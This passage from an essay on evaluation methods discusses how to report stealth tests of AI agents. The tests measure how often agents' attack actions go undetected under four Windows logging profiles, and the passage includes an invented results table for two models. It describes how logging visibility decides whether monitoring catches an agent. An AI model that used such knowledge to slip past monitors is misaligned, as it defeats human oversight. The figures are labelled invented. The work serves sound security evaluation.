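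Evaluators who want a summary can use a simpler measure than variance. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, compare results that differ in only one choice and let the analyst decide how to measure the spread. If the analyst uses the range, a model's rate varies by 0.65 on average across the four profiles (0.9 for model A and 0.4 for model B), while the two models' rates on the same profile differ by 0.2 on average. These figures are easier to understand than variance shares because they are in the same units as the score. The comparison somewhat overstates the profile's effect relative to the model's, because a range across four options tends to be wider than a range across two.

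A curve or a set of indices is worthwhile when a table would be too long to read. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of a single question about immigration and welfare. Few stealth tests will need that many. Rewolinski and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that a smaller set of well-justified analyses often gives clearer results than a very large one. Readers will likely learn more from four logging profiles with a stated purpose than from hundreds of combinations that no administrator would use.

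### Is one realistic profile enough?

If the question concerns a particular network, an evaluator can reasonably copy that network's logging and skip the extra profiles. Steegen and colleagues accept that when one choice is clearly the best, variation across the alternatives is uninformative. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its monitoring would detect an agent should test its own settings, because a score under Windows defaults would not help.

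Most published AI tests make claims about a model that extend beyond a single network, but networks differ in their logging. Uetz and colleagues found that two realistic Windows logging configurations can give different results for the same attack. If evaluators publish only one score, readers with different logging cannot tell whether it applies to them.

Choosing the profile in advance prevents evaluators from picking the one with the most striking result, but the score still depends on that choice. Steegen and colleagues make the same point about preregistration. Even when researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data, their result is still one of several they could reasonably have obtained. With passive logging, evaluators can use replay to add a second profile with so little extra work that effort is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

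### Does an average over profiles mean anything?

Another objection, which is largely correct, is that nobody should average over arbitrarily chosen profiles, because the choice of profiles can change which model scores higher. In the invented results, model B has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.45. If the evaluators had tested only Default and Baseline, model A would have led by 0.80 to 0.75.

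An average score is hard to interpret unless its weights have a clear meaning. If some networks used the Default profile and the rest used Full, Model A would go undetected more often overall only if more than 80% used Default. Evaluators could calculate a useful average for companies if they had good data on how those companies configure their logging. Weighting the four profiles equally assumes that they are equally common, as do the variance shares.

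Steegen and colleagues allow a simple average of the p-values in a multiverse as a first summary when all the choices seem plausible. But *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverse results, notes that scholars tend to prefer looking at how choices affect the results over treating the collection of estimates as the answer. In stealth tests, treating the collection as the answer would give readers an average score that may not describe any network. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the score for each logging profile and leaving the average out of the headline.

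### An example results statement

The statement below reports the invented live results. Its figures for visibility and false alerts are also invented.

> Under the Detailed profile, model A went undetected in 2 of 10 runs and model B in 5 of 10. The evaluators chose this profile for the headline result before the first scored run because it most closely matches the logging of the company that the test network imitates. Each model made ten live runs under each profile, in random order. Blocking was off and no defender responded. A run counted as detected if any of the agent's actions raised an alert within 24 hours of the start. The detection rules were the same under every profile.

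| Profile | Model A undetected (95% interval) | Model B undetected (95% interval) | Visibility, A and B | False alerts in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 of 10 (0.60 to 0.98) | 8 of 10 (0.49 to 0.94) | 0.22 and 0.24 | 18 |
| Baseline | 7 of 10 (0.40 to 0.89) | 7 of 10 (0.40 to 0.89) | 0.35 and 0.33 | 35 |
| Detailed | 2 of 10 (0.06 to 0.51) | 5 of 10 (0.24 to 0.76) | 0.81 and 0.74 | 160 |
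| Full | 0 of 10 (0 to 0.28) | 4 of 10 (0.17 to 0.69) | 0.93 and 0.86 | 410 |

> Model A's undetected-run rate fell sharply as logging increased. The results do not show which model is stealthier under any logging profile, since the smallest two-sided p-value was about 0.09, under Full. The evaluators excluded and repeated three runs in which the logging settings changed unexpectedly.

The visibility column helps explain the high rates under Default, where only 22% of model A's actions left a usable record, compared with 93% under Full. If evaluators also published the action-level score, S = 1 − V × R, readers could separate the effect of collection from the effect of the rules.

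The false-alert column shows a possible drawback of the extra detections for a defender. Full logging detected every run by model A, but it also produced about 23 times as many false alerts as Default. The evaluators monitored every run for 24 hours, so readers can compare the counts directly. If monitoring had stopped when each agent finished, the evaluators would have had to report false alerts per hour.

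The reason for choosing the headline profile matters because a model's developer, a security vendor and a government tester may each prefer a different result. In this example, a team could accurately lead with 9 of 10 undetected runs to make model A look dangerous, or with 0 of 10 to make it look harmless. If evaluators have no good reason to prefer one profile, they should put the lowest and highest rates in the headline and name the profile that produced each.
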